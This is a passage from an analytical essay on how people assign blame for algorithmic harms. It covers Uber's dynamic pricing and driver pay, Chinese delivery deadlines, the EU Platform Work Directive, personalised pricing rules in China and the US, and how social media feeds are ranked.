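Drivers can choose their own hours and still lack independence in other respects. Uber's contract let them negotiate a fare down but not up, whereas a self-employed plumber can quote a higher price for an awkward job. In 2021 the United Kingdom's Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's finding that Uber's drivers were workers, which entitled them to the minimum wage, and that their working time included waiting for requests with the app on. Platforms can reasonably reply that a company that must pay for every hour of waiting has a reason to limit how many people can log in, which would take away some of the flexibility drivers value.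 How much they would lose depends partly on how much of their time is now unpaid.

### Drivers' complaints and Uber's pay data

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps drivers use data-protection law to get their records from Uber. 258 British drivers volunteered data on more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, and fifteen drivers helped decide what to look for.

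They complained mainly about "dynamic pricing", which Uber introduced in London in early 2023. Until then, Uber had taken a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25 percent. Now it calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. It also stopped showing drivers the fares and forbade them to ask passengers. One driver had found that a passenger paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32. In response to press reports of such cases, Uber said that its share, averaged over a week, had been stable for years.

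| | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |

These figures are adjusted for inflation but do not subtract drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. Pay fell by 14 percent if waiting counts as work, but by only 3 percent under Uber's definition, which excludes waiting. Most of the loss therefore came from waiting. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting for the next job than carrying passengers. Some blamed an influx of new drivers, which sounds like a market-law explanation, but one pointed out that extra drivers cost Uber nothing, even when there is little work.

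Both sides are partly right about Uber's share of the fare. The mean is still 25 percent, as the company says, but the median has risen to 29 percent. Uber keeps more than half the fare on some trips and loses money on others. It also now takes a larger share of expensive fares, which the mean doesn't show because it counts every trip equally. If Uber keeps £1 of a £10 fare and £16 of a £40 fare, its share still averages 25 percent, but it keeps £17 of the £50 total. Under the old rule it would have kept £12.50. Binns and colleagues estimate that what Uber keeps from each hour of a driver's trips, before its other costs, rose by 38 percent between 2020–22 and 2023–24.

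Drivers also said they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained a statistical model on more than 60 facts about each trip, such as distance and time of day. When trained on trips from 2021, the model predicted 2022 pay well, with a score of 0.84 where 1 is perfect. When trained on 2022 trips, its predictions for 2023 were far worse than guessing the average every time. Predictions for 2024 based on 2023 trips worked again, so experienced drivers may be able to relearn the pattern.

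The data offer less support for some drivers' suspicion that the system offered them less work after they refused jobs. One driver wondered, after refusing two jobs, whether the system was "trying to ignore me". Drivers whose pay held up did tend to accept more jobs, but the difference was small and could have other causes.

Volunteers for a campaigning organisation may have had more trouble with Uber than the rest of Uber's 100,000 British drivers. Demand and the number of drivers also changed in 2023, so the researchers do not claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. However, Uber itself introduced the new way of dividing fares. Of 114 drivers who worked throughout the two years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

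### Delivery deadlines in China

On 8 September 2020 the Chinese magazine Renwu published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", the investigation that Chuang later translated. It covered Meituan and its main rival, Alibaba's Ele.me. A former manager of a Meituan delivery station recalled that the time limit for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Some riders lost half their fee if they were a minute late.

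Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) describes how riders sped and ran red lights to avoid penalties. The software adapted to the faster deliveries by shortening the time limit, so riders had to go faster still. One Shanghai rider estimated that he could deliver only half as many orders if he obeyed every traffic law. In the first half of 2019, Shanghai police recorded 325 accidents involving parcel and food couriers, with five deaths.

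The riders mixed the framings in their explanations. One complained that the app measured distances in a straight line: "The system thinks we are helicopters". Another said in an interview published by Progressive International (2020) that riders ran red lights because they had no choice and that the platform "doesn't care".

Renwu's own evidence suggests that people share responsibility with the software. In heavy rain, Meituan's system stopped sending jobs to a rider who already had 12 orders, but a station manager could add more by hand. An Ele.me supervisor said such intervention was meant to push every rider to the limit. The managers were under pressure too, since late deliveries reduced their pay and the platforms could drop the worst-performing stations. Meituan and Ele.me had also outsourced their riders to labour contractors in 2017, which, Caixin notes, reduced the platforms' liability.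 With so many parties involved, it would be hard to blame any one of them for an accident, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands.

Ele.me responded within a day. Mowbray (2020) reported that its app would let customers click "I'm willing to wait 5/10 minutes more" when they paid, and that the company would not penalize the rider for that delay. It also promised not to punish riders with good records for being late. "The system is dead, but human beings are living," the company said, in a statement translated in Sixth Tone's *After Viral Exposé, China’s Takeout Platforms Vow to ‘Do Better’*. But it was asking its customers to be flexible. If a customer did not click and the rider then had an accident, the customer would seem partly to blame for a deadline that Ele.me had set.

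Many people objected to this. Pandaily's *Chinese Food Delivery Platforms Embroiled in Controversy Over Responses to Popular Investigative* quotes a user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu who blamed "the platform's algorithm" for exploiting riders and accused Ele.me of shifting its responsibility. Tang Jiansheng, an official of the Shanghai Consumer Council, argued that platforms write the rules for riders and customers merely order through the platform, so it is illogical to hold customers responsible when riders break traffic laws. A commentary in China Daily, a state newspaper, also placed the responsibility on the companies. In a Zhihu poll of about 380,000 people, 69 percent said that waiting five more minutes would not solve the riders' problems. Participants were self-selected, and the question was about whether the measure would work, so the poll is only indirect evidence of whom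 people blamed.

Meituan, by contrast, accepted responsibility, calling the matter "a system problem" that the people behind the system had to solve. It promised riders eight minutes of leeway and longer limits in bad weather. Riders replied that they still faced impossible routes, and one Weibo user predicted that riders would use the extra minutes to take more orders. That seems likely as long as pay depends on the number of deliveries.

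The authorities' first responses did little for riders. Police in several cities were already fining them for traffic offences. In November 2020 China's internet regulator urged technology companies not to let people become "prisoners to algorithms", but it was referring to consumers.

### The Platform Work Directive

People who see the software as a means of control consider an extra eight minutes a small concession. They want to change the balance of power through employment status, access to data, human review and collective bargaining. The European Union's Platform Work Directive partly addresses each of these demands. No government voted against it in October 2024, and only Germany abstained, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026).

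The directive presumes that a worker is an employee if the platform controls the work, and the company has to prove otherwise. The European Commission estimates that companies wrongly treat one in five platform workers as self-employed. Until now, these workers have mostly had to sue for employee status. After Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that couriers for the delivery company Glovo were employees, the authorities sought about €450 million in contributions and fines, as Simet and Bacciarelli report.

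Platforms must also tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and must not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. Information alone may not help an individual driver much. When Binns and colleagues opened the records that Uber had released under existing law, they found 40 to 45 files per driver and no trip number to connect a fare with a payment, so they had to match the two by timestamp.

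The right to human review builds on European data-protection law, which already restricts decisions by software alone when the effects are serious. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million under that law. The case began with a complaint by a French human-rights group on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software flagged drivers for suspected fraud, such as needless detours, and suspended them without an employee's involvement. The regulator says that some drivers with low ratings also permanently lost their accounts without an employee's involvement.

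Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber denies ever automating permanent closures, says most suspensions were brief, and notes that only 126 European drivers lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. According to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company also says it dropped the policies years ago, and it plans to appeal. The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that "a computer should not make decisions on its own". Her wording fits the independent-agent framing, but she was explaining a fine on the company, which shows that people can speak of a computer as deciding and still hold its owner responsible for letting it decide.

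Human review can correct mistakes. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. Human review would have helped Marta, the invented courier, less, because an employee could have compared her acceptance rate with the new minimum and confirmed the closure of her account.

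Marta's real grievance is the new minimum, and workers can challenge a rule like that more effectively as a group. The directive requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before changing their systems, and to give workers a private way to talk to one another. Consultation is weaker than bargaining because a company can listen to objections and go ahead anyway, but it would still reveal some rules before they do harm. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced couriers' access to shifts when they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike.

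Most of these rights do not yet exist in national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the December deadline, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, but unions fear that some countries will use the new legislation to weaken existing labour laws, according to Stawiska.

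## Personalised prices in China and the United States

Some Uber drivers suspected that the company's software treated them differently, and many shoppers suspect that they are shown different prices from other people. Personalised pricing means charging customers different prices for the same thing based on data about them. Chinese users have complained about it since about 2018, and Chinese regulators now forbid it on e-commerce platforms. American regulators have mostly asked companies to tell customers when they do it, although a few states go further.

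### Two customers and one pair of headphones

In this invented example, an online shop pays $10 for a pair of headphones. From past purchases, it correctly estimates that Wei will pay up to $100 for them and Lena up to $60.

| | Wei pays | Lena pays | Shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price of $60 | $60 | $60 | $100 |
| One price of $100 | $100 | does not buy | $90 |
| Personalised prices | $100 | $60 | $140 |

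A shop that had to charge everyone the same price would charge $60. Personalised prices earn it $40 more, all of it from Wei, and Lena is no better off. But if the headphones cost the shop $40, its best single price is $100, which is too much for Lena. Personalised pricing then lets her buy a pair she would have gone without, and Wei pays $100 either way.

The shop can charge Wei $100 only if he doesn't look elsewhere, so it also benefits from knowing whether he compares prices. This worries the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law. Its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) includes the example of a ride-hailing company that charges a passenger more because she doesn't have a rival's app on her phone. The FTC adds that the economic research is limited, but that some customers seem to gain while others lose, and that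 customers are less likely to benefit as the methods become more sophisticated.

Surge pricing is different because it raises the fare for everyone in an area. If the shop ran short of headphones after a late shipment and raised the price from $60 to $80, Wei and Lena would both see $80. With personalised prices, Wei sees $100 and Lena sees $60 at the same moment, however many headphones are in stock. Supply and demand can't explain that gap, except in the limited sense that Wei wants the headphones more. A company accused of personalising prices therefore gains little by attributing the difference to the laws of the market, unless it can show that it offered the two prices at different times.

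### "Big data swindling"

Around 2018, users of the Chinese social networks Weibo and Zhihu began comparing the prices on their phones and posting screenshots. Ahmed's *One understanding of algorithmic discrimination in China* reports that they found travel, ride-hailing, shopping and entertainment apps quoting different prices depending on the user's device and location and on whether the account was new.

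They called this *dashuju shashu*. *Dashuju* means big data, and *shashu*, roughly "killing the familiar", is an older expression for taking advantage of a friend or relative. Ahmed translates the phrase as "big data swindling", and Sixth Tone's *Can a New Regulation Fix China’s ‘Big Data Backstabbing’ Problem?* uses "backstabbing".

Calling a higher price *shashu* accuses the seller not just of greed but of betraying the customer's trust, as a friend would by overcharging her. The app can guess what a regular customer will pay because she has bought from it so often, so her loyalty makes the higher price possible. Sixth Tone quotes a joke about this: "It's the people who know you best who hurt you the most." The accusation of betrayal implies that the seller owed the customer better treatment, which a market does not. People who use the word are therefore mostly using the company-tool framing,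 in which big data is the company's weapon.

Cartoonists were less consistent. In one newspaper cartoon that Ahmed describes, the phone has red eyes and a meat cleaver, as if it had chosen its victim. In another, a merchant reaches out through the phone's screen holding the cleaver. The state news agency Xinhua published a third, in which the phone holds the knife but the words on its screen refer to "certain internet companies".

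The means-of-control framing is less common. Ahmed observes that critics attacked the platforms' dominance but seldom asked which groups the higher prices hurt, even though a person's phone or neighbourhood gives some indication of income. She thought the harsh conditions of delivery riders drew livelier debate.

The platforms denied the practice and attributed the differences to discounts for new users and to prices that changed with stock. Some academics agreed that users' reports were unreliable. A pair of screenshots is weak evidence, since two people rarely search at the same second and the last cheap room may have sold in between. The platforms' point about discounts is less convincing, because they were conceding that a loyal customer can pay more than a new one. Kahneman and his colleagues found with snow shovels and lettuces that people judge fairness by the price they think of as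 usual, so the difference looks like a favour to new users if the listed price seems normal, and like a penalty on regular customers if the new user's price does.

In March 2019 the Beijing Consumers Association published a survey in which 88 percent of respondents thought the practice was widespread and 57 percent said it had happened to them. The second figure reflects suspicion as much as experience, because customers seldom see what other people pay. According to Ahmed, the survey also found that this secrecy would make it almost impossible for users to defend their rights in court.

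### The Trip.com judgment and the 2026 rules

In July 2020, Hu, a long-standing, high-tier user of the travel site Trip.com, booked a lake-view room at a Hilton hotel for nearly 2,900 yuan (about $415). When she checked out, her invoice listed the room at just under 1,400 yuan. Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026) reports that a court in Zhejiang province ruled for her in 2021 and ordered Trip.com to refund the difference and pay her a total of nearly 4,800 yuan.

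People often cite the ruling as the first in which a Chinese court recognised price discrimination using big data. Hu's invoice was better evidence than a screenshot because it did not depend on a second person searching at the same time. Although it showed how far her price exceeded the listed one, it did not show what Trip.com would have charged a new customer that day.

A 2019 e-commerce law in China had already restricted prices based on customers' interests and habits. Draft antitrust guidelines in November 2020 provided only that regulators "may consider" such pricing when they look for discriminatory treatment, and they allowed first-time discounts. On 7 January 2026, several government agencies prohibited platforms from using data profiles to offer different users different prices for the same thing. One Weibo user called the ban "a way of covertly admitting" that the profiling had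 been real.

Guo Ru, a product manager at a large internet company, doubts that the practice will end. She told Sixth Tone that openly charging two prices is now too risky because anyone can take a screenshot. But she said platforms may show everyone the same price and give new users larger coupons. Wei and Lena would then both see headphones for $100, and Lena would have a $40 coupon.

Guo has written that she spent years as an "accomplice to an evil algorithm", a phrase that blames both the algorithm and herself. On the social network Xiaohongshu, she suggests searching for goods on a cheap Android phone, or copying a sentence about expensive fares to the phone's clipboard in the hope that an app will read it and lower the price. Other users clear their cookies and use the same pink dinosaur avatar to make themselves harder to profile. These people may well blame the companies, but they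 target the software because it is the only part of the company they can reach. Guo admits that such tricks have clear limits.

### 68,769 comments

The Beijing survey had 3,185 respondents. *Research on Chinese Consumers’ Attitudes Analysis of Big-Data Driven Price Discrimination* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) drew on a larger and less prompted body of opinion. It collected 68,769 comments posted between January 2018 and June 2021 on six platforms, including Weibo, Zhihu and TikTok.

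The researchers first chose eight topics with the help of software that groups words which tend to occur together. Four topics cover what people know about the practice: high prices for regular customers, the platforms involved, targeted marketing, and differences between phones. The other four cover what people intend to do about it: refuse to buy the product, stop using the app, protect themselves (for instance by complaining), or call for regulation. A second program assigned each comment to one of the 256 possible combinations of topics, and a third estimated whether the comment's tone was positive, neutral or negative.

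About 61 percent of the comments were negative, 24 percent positive and 15 percent neutral. Comments about high prices for regular customers were the most often negative, at 69 percent, and those about targeted marketing the least often, at 42 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that people find targeted marketing useful for choosing what to buy. A quarter of the comments expressed a feeling without addressing any of the topics. More than 8 percent called for regulation. These rarely mentioned self-protection, so the people who want the state to act and those who defend themselves seem to be largely separate groups.

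The anger over how regular customers are treated fits the idea of betrayal, but the study provides little evidence about blame, because none of its eight topics records whom a writer holds responsible. A comment that condemns the delivery company Meituan, whose name occurs 5,174 times, and one that recommends it over a rival would both count under "platforms". The topics also don't distinguish "the algorithm cheated me" (the independent-agent framing) from "they cheated me with an algorithm" (the company-tool framing). Chinese users mostly discuss the practice under a name that already contains an accusation, so the collection probably includes few people who think the prices simply follow supply and demand.

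The calls for regulation come closest to a measure of blame. The word "punishment" occurs 2,800 times in these comments, often with "state", and "supervision" often occurs with "capital". People who want the state to punish capital clearly hold companies responsible, and some may have the means-of-control framing in mind.

Wang and colleagues describe the percentages as shares of consumers, but they are shares of comments, and one user can post many. Almost a quarter of the comments were classed as positive, which is odd for such an unpopular practice. The program that judged tone treats each word as independent of the others, so it could easily classify sarcastic thanks as sincere. To measure blame, human readers would have to take a random sample of comments and record whom each one accuses.

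### When an algorithm sets the price

People outside China also dislike personalised prices. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *Does everyone have a price?*, surveyed two representative samples of about 1,200 Dutch people each. A vast majority thought online price discrimination was unfair and should be banned. Respondents disliked some pricing strategies that companies have used for decades almost as much. Like the snow-shovel survey, this study does not show whether using software to set prices makes people more or less angry.

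Duani, Barasch and Morwitz (2024) tested this in *Demographic Pricing in the Digital Age*, using prices that vary by characteristics such as age and sex. According to Columbia Business School, they ran four experiments, each with 276 to 469 participants recruited through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. In one, more than 350 people imagined that they were looking for insurance and came across an article revealing that an insurer charged people differently depending on their age, gender and socioeconomic status. Some participants learned that a sales manager set the prices, and others that an algorithm did.

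Participants who read about the algorithm rated the prices fairer and were more likely to say they would buy. Participants felt less judged by an algorithm than by a person, and thought its decisions were less exploitative and more justified. "They see it more as just math, not personal," Barasch said in University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination*. People also react more mildly to biased algorithms in hiring experiments.

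The effect weakened when prices varied by time instead of by customer, so it may not help a company accused of surge pricing. It also weakened when the different prices served a social purpose, such as lower prices for poorer customers. USC Marshall School of Business' *Research* (2024) reports that participants preferred a human to set the price in this second case, a finding that is not in the paper's abstract.

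People's reactions may also depend on how human the algorithm seems. In a hotel experiment described in UNSW BusinessThink's *What really happens when tourists turn to algorithms for fair pricing?*, participants learned after booking that the hotel had offered the same room for less. They reacted less negatively if an algorithm with few human features had set the price. If the algorithm seemed human, they reacted much as they did to a person. This is consistent with the idea that resentment depends on mind perception, since people do not usually take offence at something that cannot intend to cheat them.

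An employee who blames the software can therefore help her company. In 2019 a tech entrepreneur complained that his Apple credit card limit was 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. By his account, a customer service representative told them, "I swear we're not discriminating; it's just the algorithm." New York's financial regulator later found that Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, had not discriminated by sex, but the representative could hardly have known that. Duani warns that if people find algorithmic discrimination less unfair, they may be slower to speak out about it.

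These findings may still be consistent with the reaction in China, where people were furious even though they knew that software was involved. The experiments compare an algorithm with a human manager, and nobody knows how angry Chinese users would have been at a manager who looked up their old orders by hand. People can also rate an algorithm's prices as fairer than a manager's and still think them unfair.

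The two groups were also judging different things. An insurer can apply a rule about age to strangers, which may well feel impersonal. Chinese users objected to prices based on their own history with a company, which are personal by definition. Anyone who says *shashu* has also already concluded that the company is exploiting her, while much of the algorithm's advantage in the experiments came from people's impression that it was not exploitative. The most likely explanation is that people are lenient towards an algorithm when they think of it as the one setting the price, but not once they see it as a company's tool. Researchers could test this by describing the same pricing system to one group in neutral terms and to another as big data swindling.

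### "Surveillance pricing" in the United States

Americans also disagree about what to call the practice. The FTC called it "surveillance pricing" under its previous chair, Lina Khan. Businesses and the current chair, Andrew Ferguson, have criticised that term, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and the FTC now uses "personalized pricing". The newer name could almost describe a service, without the older one's suggestion that companies spy on people to control them.

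In January 2025 the FTC reported that grocers, clothing companies and others were using outside firms to tailor online prices. *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (Durbin, 2026) says that the data included shoppers' locations, browsing histories and how long they left items in a virtual basket. In one hypothetical example, a shopper profiled as a new parent sees the more expensive baby thermometers first. Each thermometer could cost the same for everyone, so two people who compared prices would find no difference. Guo says that most price discrimination in China works this way.

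It is still unclear how often American shops charge individuals different prices, and rumours have spread. Walmart plans to install digital shelf labels in all its American stores by the end of 2026, according to Modern Retail's *‘It’s not our approach’* (2026). Some social media posts falsely imply that the labels will scan shoppers' faces or phones to set individual prices. Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, replied, "We price the product, not the person," according to AsiaOne's *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (2026).

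Shelf labels are poorly suited to personalised prices because they show everyone in the aisle the same number. A store could more easily use them to raise prices for all shoppers at busy times, but researchers who followed one grocery chain found "virtually no surge pricing" after it introduced the labels. The rumour is therefore wrong, though companies have encouraged such suspicions by not always being open about what data they collect. A promise about shelf prices also doesn't cover what a retailer does with coupons and online offers. Katie Thomas, who studies consumer behaviour at the consulting firm Kearney, sees a struggle over whether companies or shoppers will have the power, a view close to the means-of-control framing.

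Legislators in at least 30 states considered pricing bills in 2026. Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut have restricted the use of shoppers' personal data to set prices, though Maryland's and New Jersey's restrictions focus on groceries and exempt certain loyalty discounts. New York's law instead requires most companies that set prices with customers' data to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data", as quoted in RetailWire's *Should Retailers Reveal Algorithmic Pricing Schemes?* (2025).

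The National Retail Federation, a trade association, argued in court that the compulsory label violated the right to free speech. The argument failed, and the law took effect on 10 November 2025, according to Olshan's *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is Now in Effect*. Companies that leave out the label risk penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, according to Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026).

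The FTC proposed a national policy on personalised pricing on 19 August 2026. Congress has not given it the power to ban the practice outright, so it relies on a general law against unfair or deceptive practices. It argues that a shopper who sees a listed price reasonably expects everyone else to see the same one. Under the proposal, a company that personalises a price should say so clearly and explain on what basis it does this and what types of data it uses. Calling the price "specially selected" would not be enough. The FTC's examples of likely violations include a grocer who secretly charges more for milk because several children live in the house, and a hotel that charges more because it believes the guest is travelling to a funeral.

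### What disclosure offers an angry customer

The FTC expects informed customers to protect themselves, for example by browsing privately, correcting wrong data or going to another shop. *The effects of online disclosure about personalised pricing on consumers*, a 2021 paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes a laboratory experiment in Ireland and Chile. Disclosures, however, did little to help participants notice or understand personalised prices, and the researchers could not confirm any effect on what people bought. On average, participants thought the practice was unfair and wanted it banned.

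Suppose that Wei, who paid $100 for his headphones, already blames the shop. New York's label would confirm his suspicion. That would be useful, since Chinese users spent years collecting screenshots while the platforms denied everything. But he would not learn from the label that Lena paid $60. He would learn more from the kind of notice the FTC wants, for instance that the shop had used his earlier purchases to estimate what he would pay. He could then buy his next pair elsewhere, if another shop sells them.

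New York's label also says that an algorithm set the price, a description that made people more lenient in the experiments by Duani and colleagues. The words "using your personal data" may make them less lenient. Legislators could have avoided the problem by requiring the shop to write "We set this price using your personal data".

Disclosure alone falls well short of accountability. The FTC compares its proposal to the law on credit reports, under which a borrower who gets worse terms because of a report must be told why and can dispute errors in it. Wei would have no such right, because the policy statement "does not confer any rights on any person". A notice might still help him indirectly, by giving regulators or a lawyer evidence to use. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* mentions a growing number of class actions over prices based on customers'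 data.

A shop that displays an accurate notice could keep charging Wei $100. The FTC declines for now to say whether personalised pricing can be unfair even when a company fully discloses it. The privacy organisation EPIC and several consumer groups have urged the agency to treat the practice itself as unfair. The Center for American Progress's *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* calls for limits on how businesses may use personal data to set prices.

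## Social media feeds, from Twitter's 2016 timeline to TikTok

Online shops use customer data to set prices, and social media companies use similar data to decide which posts each person sees first. Nobody pays to read a feed, so users complain instead that it hides their friends' posts, buries their own or keeps them scrolling past midnight. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury had to decide whether two companies were liable to a young woman for how they had built their apps.

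### How a feed ranks posts

A ranked feed starts with a pool of posts that a user could see. For each post, software predicts how likely she is to like it, comment on it or react in other ways. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and puts the post with the highest total first. The software learns to make these predictions from people's past behavior, but the company chooses which reactions count and how much.

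Suppose an app has two posts to show a user named Noor. In one, a friend shares photos of her new baby, and in the other, a stranger rants about cyclists.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts as one like | Score if a comment counts as five likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby photos | 40% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Rant | 10% | 20% | 0.30 | 1.10 |

The photos come first if a comment counts as one like, but the rant moves ahead once a comment counts as more than two, even though Noor and the posts have not changed. The company could also predict whether Noor will hide a post and give that prediction a negative weight, which might push the rant back down.

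Noor contributes to the result, because her past arguments with strangers lead the app to predict that she will comment on the rant. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, was also right to tell users that their reach depends on what their posts are competing with, but he left out the weights, which can matter a good deal. Bose (2026), in *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X*, cites a randomised experiment on the social network Bluesky around the 2024 American election. Feeds ranked for engagement increased contentious political content and moral outrage, while people with chronological feeds saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform just as much.

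### #RIPTwitter

In February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would soon stop showing the newest tweets first and let an algorithm order tweets by relevance to each user. The report was wrong, and Twitter added only some small features that promoted relevant tweets. But people protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter for five days.

In *Algorithms ruin everything*, DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz collected 250,482 of these tweets. Removing retweets and tweets in other languages left 102,827, from about 71,000 accounts. Three student coders read a random sample of 10,050 and recorded each tweet's tone, the kind of reaction it expressed and any folk theory about what the algorithm would do. They compared their answers on the first 4,572 tweets until they mostly agreed, then worked alone, with a second coder checking a fifth of the rest. The researchers used this sample to train software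 that classified the remaining 92,777 tweets.

Of the tweets the students read, 68 percent were negative and only 77 were positive. Most contained no theory of the algorithm. The table shows how the theories were distributed among the 2,321 tweets that contained one, and among those the software picked out.

| Folk theory | What the algorithm will do | Hand-coded | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Affect the timeline in some unspecified way | 33.5% | 39.5% |
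| Opposition | Destroy the chronological order | 30.7% | 32.6% |
| Popularity | Favour popular posts or accounts | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| Platform-directed | Show what Twitter wants people to see | 11.5% | 8.8% |
| Relevance | Guess what the user wants to see | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Comparison | Copy another platform, such as Facebook | 4.9% | 1.8% |

(The published paper gives 20.7 percent for hand-coded opposition theories, but its own count of 713 tweets works out at 30.7 percent.)

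The generic and opposition theories, which together make up almost two-thirds of the hand-coded total, are about the algorithm itself. In the tweet "Algorithms ruin everything", for example, the algorithm is an outside force that nobody in particular is using. Only the platform-directed theory is about Twitter's purposes, such as promoting advertisers. Of about 8,300 hand-coded tweets that expressed a reaction, only 126 called the change a cash grab or something similar. The relevance theory can be about either the algorithm or Twitter. One user wrote of tweets "IT feels you'd wish to see", as if the algorithm had feelings, while another told Twitter, "Let me decide what I want to see".

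These figures may not show that the independent-agent framing was the most popular, because DeVito and colleagues classified how people thought the algorithm would work and did not record whom they blamed. They treat "Twitter don't change your algorithm" as an example of an abstract theory, although its writer clearly thought that Twitter would make the decision. Many of the angriest tweets insulted the company or its chief executive, and some threatened them. People were also reacting to news of a company's plan, so they had little need to explain whose plan it was. Many users probably had only a vague idea of the algorithm but still blamed the company.

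Tweets with a more specific theory also tended to make a more specific complaint. Users who followed live sport or breaking news could explain what they would lose, and one joked that Twitter would show news of an earthquake after some cat pictures. A company can respond to a specific complaint, for instance by keeping a chronological option, but "Algorithms ruin everything" doesn't identify a problem it can fix. DeVito and colleagues can't tell whether people's theories shaped their complaints or people came up with the theories afterward to justify them.

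### Why some users resent reminders to take a break

People who have used ranked feeds for years often have firmer views about the companies' motives. For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026) held seven design workshops in 2024 with 21 people who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, either diagnosed by a doctor or self-diagnosed. Participants described how feeds affected them, then designed a platform that would be better for their wellbeing.

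One of their explanations, which Milton and colleagues call the "theory of corporate intentions", was that companies deliberately design feeds to keep people on the platform and make money from them, even at the expense of their wellbeing. One participant said that companies "know their algorithm is addictive". This is the company-tool framing, and the researchers connect it to the platform-directed theory from the Twitter study.

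In a related theory, "engagement abuse", participants thought that feeds use every interaction to keep people engaged. One complained that platforms don't distinguish between clicking on something "because you like it or hate it". If Noor corrects the stranger's claims about cyclists, the app may count that as interest and show her more rants.

These beliefs affected how participants saw the platforms' attempts to help. Some apps show messages telling people to stop scrolling or take a break. One participant found them "very patronizing because it was from the platform", but another found similar messages helpful when they came from creators. The participants were probably reacting to the motive they saw behind the messages rather than to the content.

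This evidence comes from very few people. The researchers recruited participants who had reason to worry about their mental health and then asked them about it, so the study cannot show how common the resentment is. But the reaction makes sense, because a person who thinks a company built its feed to hook her has little reason to trust its advice to stop.

Participants blamed algorithms as well as companies. They said that algorithms fail to understand the "emotional weight" of a post, and one felt that the "algorithm is testing" users when unwanted content came back. They wanted control most of all, and some looked for a way to reset their feeds. One had blocked unwanted accounts "like seven times" and still saw the same content. They did not want to abolish recommendations, which had also shown them people with experiences like their own.

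### Race and the TikTok feed

TikTok's main feed, the For You page, is an endless series of videos, mostly from strangers, that the app selects by inferring what the viewer likes. In interviews that Karizat and colleagues published in 2021, users said they believed the feed filters out people because of their race, body size, disability or sexuality. This belief, which the researchers called the identity strainer theory, fits the means-of-control framing because the users think the feed reinforces existing inequalities.

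In *'Filtered Out' But Not Forgotten*, Parfaite (2024) studied Black TikTok users through a survey and an analysis of how they talk about the algorithm. She argues that the identity strainer theory makes these users sound too passive. Some use subtle strategies to influence what the feed shows them, some test how it is biased, and some just watch for signs of harm. In the survey, people who saw their race as central to their identity tended to find the feed both responsive to them and insensitive, a conflict Parfaite calls "algorithmic dissonance".

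Parfaite says she does not want to present the algorithm as inherently racist. Because she studies what users perceive, her research explains how people live with a suspicion of bias but cannot show whether the suspicion is correct.

A feed could disadvantage Black creators even if nobody gave it information about race. Suppose an app shows every new video to 1,000 people and promotes it further only if at least 350 watch to the end. Of the 400 people who would have finished one creator's video, 80 skip it because she is Black. Only 320 finish it, so the app stops promoting it. Both the viewers' prejudice and the company's promotion rule contributed to her smaller audience.

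### When the platform denies it

In June 2020 four Black creators sued YouTube, accusing it of knowingly using algorithms to remove their content and limit their advertising income. *Critical Algorithmic Literacy* (Cotter, 2020) reports that Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, responded, "It's not like our systems understand race", and that a spokesman said the company had gone to great lengths to make its systems neutral. Wojcicki's statement could be true even if Black creators did worse for a reason like the one in the example above. It was still relevant to the lawsuit, because the creators accused YouTube of discriminating on purpose.

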